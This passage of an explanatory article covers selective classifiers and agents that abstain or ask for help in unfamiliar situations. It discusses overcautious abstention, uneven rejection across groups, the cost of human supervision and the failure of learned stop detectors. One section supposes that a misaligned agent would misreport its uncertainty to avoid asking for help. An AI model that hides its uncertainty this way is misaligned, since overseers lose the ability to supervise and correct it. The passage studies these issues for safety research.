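The guarantee covers only what happens before the agent stops. In Goel and colleagues' example, a car trained on dry roads meets a blizzard and pulls over. On a motorway with no hard shoulder, stopping might be the most dangerous choice. The method also needs an expert who has already driven in the new conditions.

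### Too much caution

Shah and colleagues warned that a learner can be too cautious to be useful if it answers only when all the rules that fit its training data agree. For example, if no training photograph had a yellow pixel, the learner would have to reject every cat or dog photograph that had one, although any sensible classifier would label them correctly.

With a smaller hypothesis space, a learner abstains less often, but its guarantee is less secure. If the learner in the XOR example considers only rules that use a single bit, it never abstains. It would give no warning if the true rule were XOR, because its hypothesis space excludes the rule that would have made a different prediction.

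A selective classifier may also reject some groups more often than others. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using their method where some groups are missing from the training data. Commercial systems that classified gender from photographs were highly inaccurate for people with dark skin, probably because their training images showed mostly light-skinned faces. A selective classifier might instead give no answer for these people. Goldwasser and colleagues recommend collecting more varied data, even if it costs more, or not using machine learning at all.

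### Who answers the questions?

An agent that asks for help needs someone to answer. If 10,000 agents each asked one question an hour and each answer took a minute, about 167 people would have to be answering at any time. Another AI system could answer some of the questions, but it might generalize badly in the same unfamiliar situations.

Plaut argues that nobody should deploy agents in high-stakes settings unless people can at least partly supervise them. He admits that commercial pressure may lead companies to deploy unsupervised agents anyway, which is one reason he also studies agents that act cautiously on their own.

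### An agent that does not want to ask

The methods for agents assume that the agent reports its uncertainty honestly. Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent would probably misreport it and avoid asking for help. He intends his approach for use in training, to produce agents that are unsure of their objective and therefore have a reason to ask, rather than for catching misaligned agents after deployment.

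But learning when to ask also depends on generalization. If all the unfamiliar situations in training involve blurred images, the rules "ask when unsure" and "ask when the image is blurred" get the same score. An agent that learned the second rule would walk past the moved coin without asking, even without any intent to conceal anything.

Rejectron does not have this problem, because the algorithm, not h, determines what to reject. Developers could similarly use a separate system to determine when an agent must stop. But nobody knows how to search all the rules that fit a large neural network's training data for one that disagrees with the network, so in practice the separate system would be another learned detector, like the ones that failed on CoinRun.
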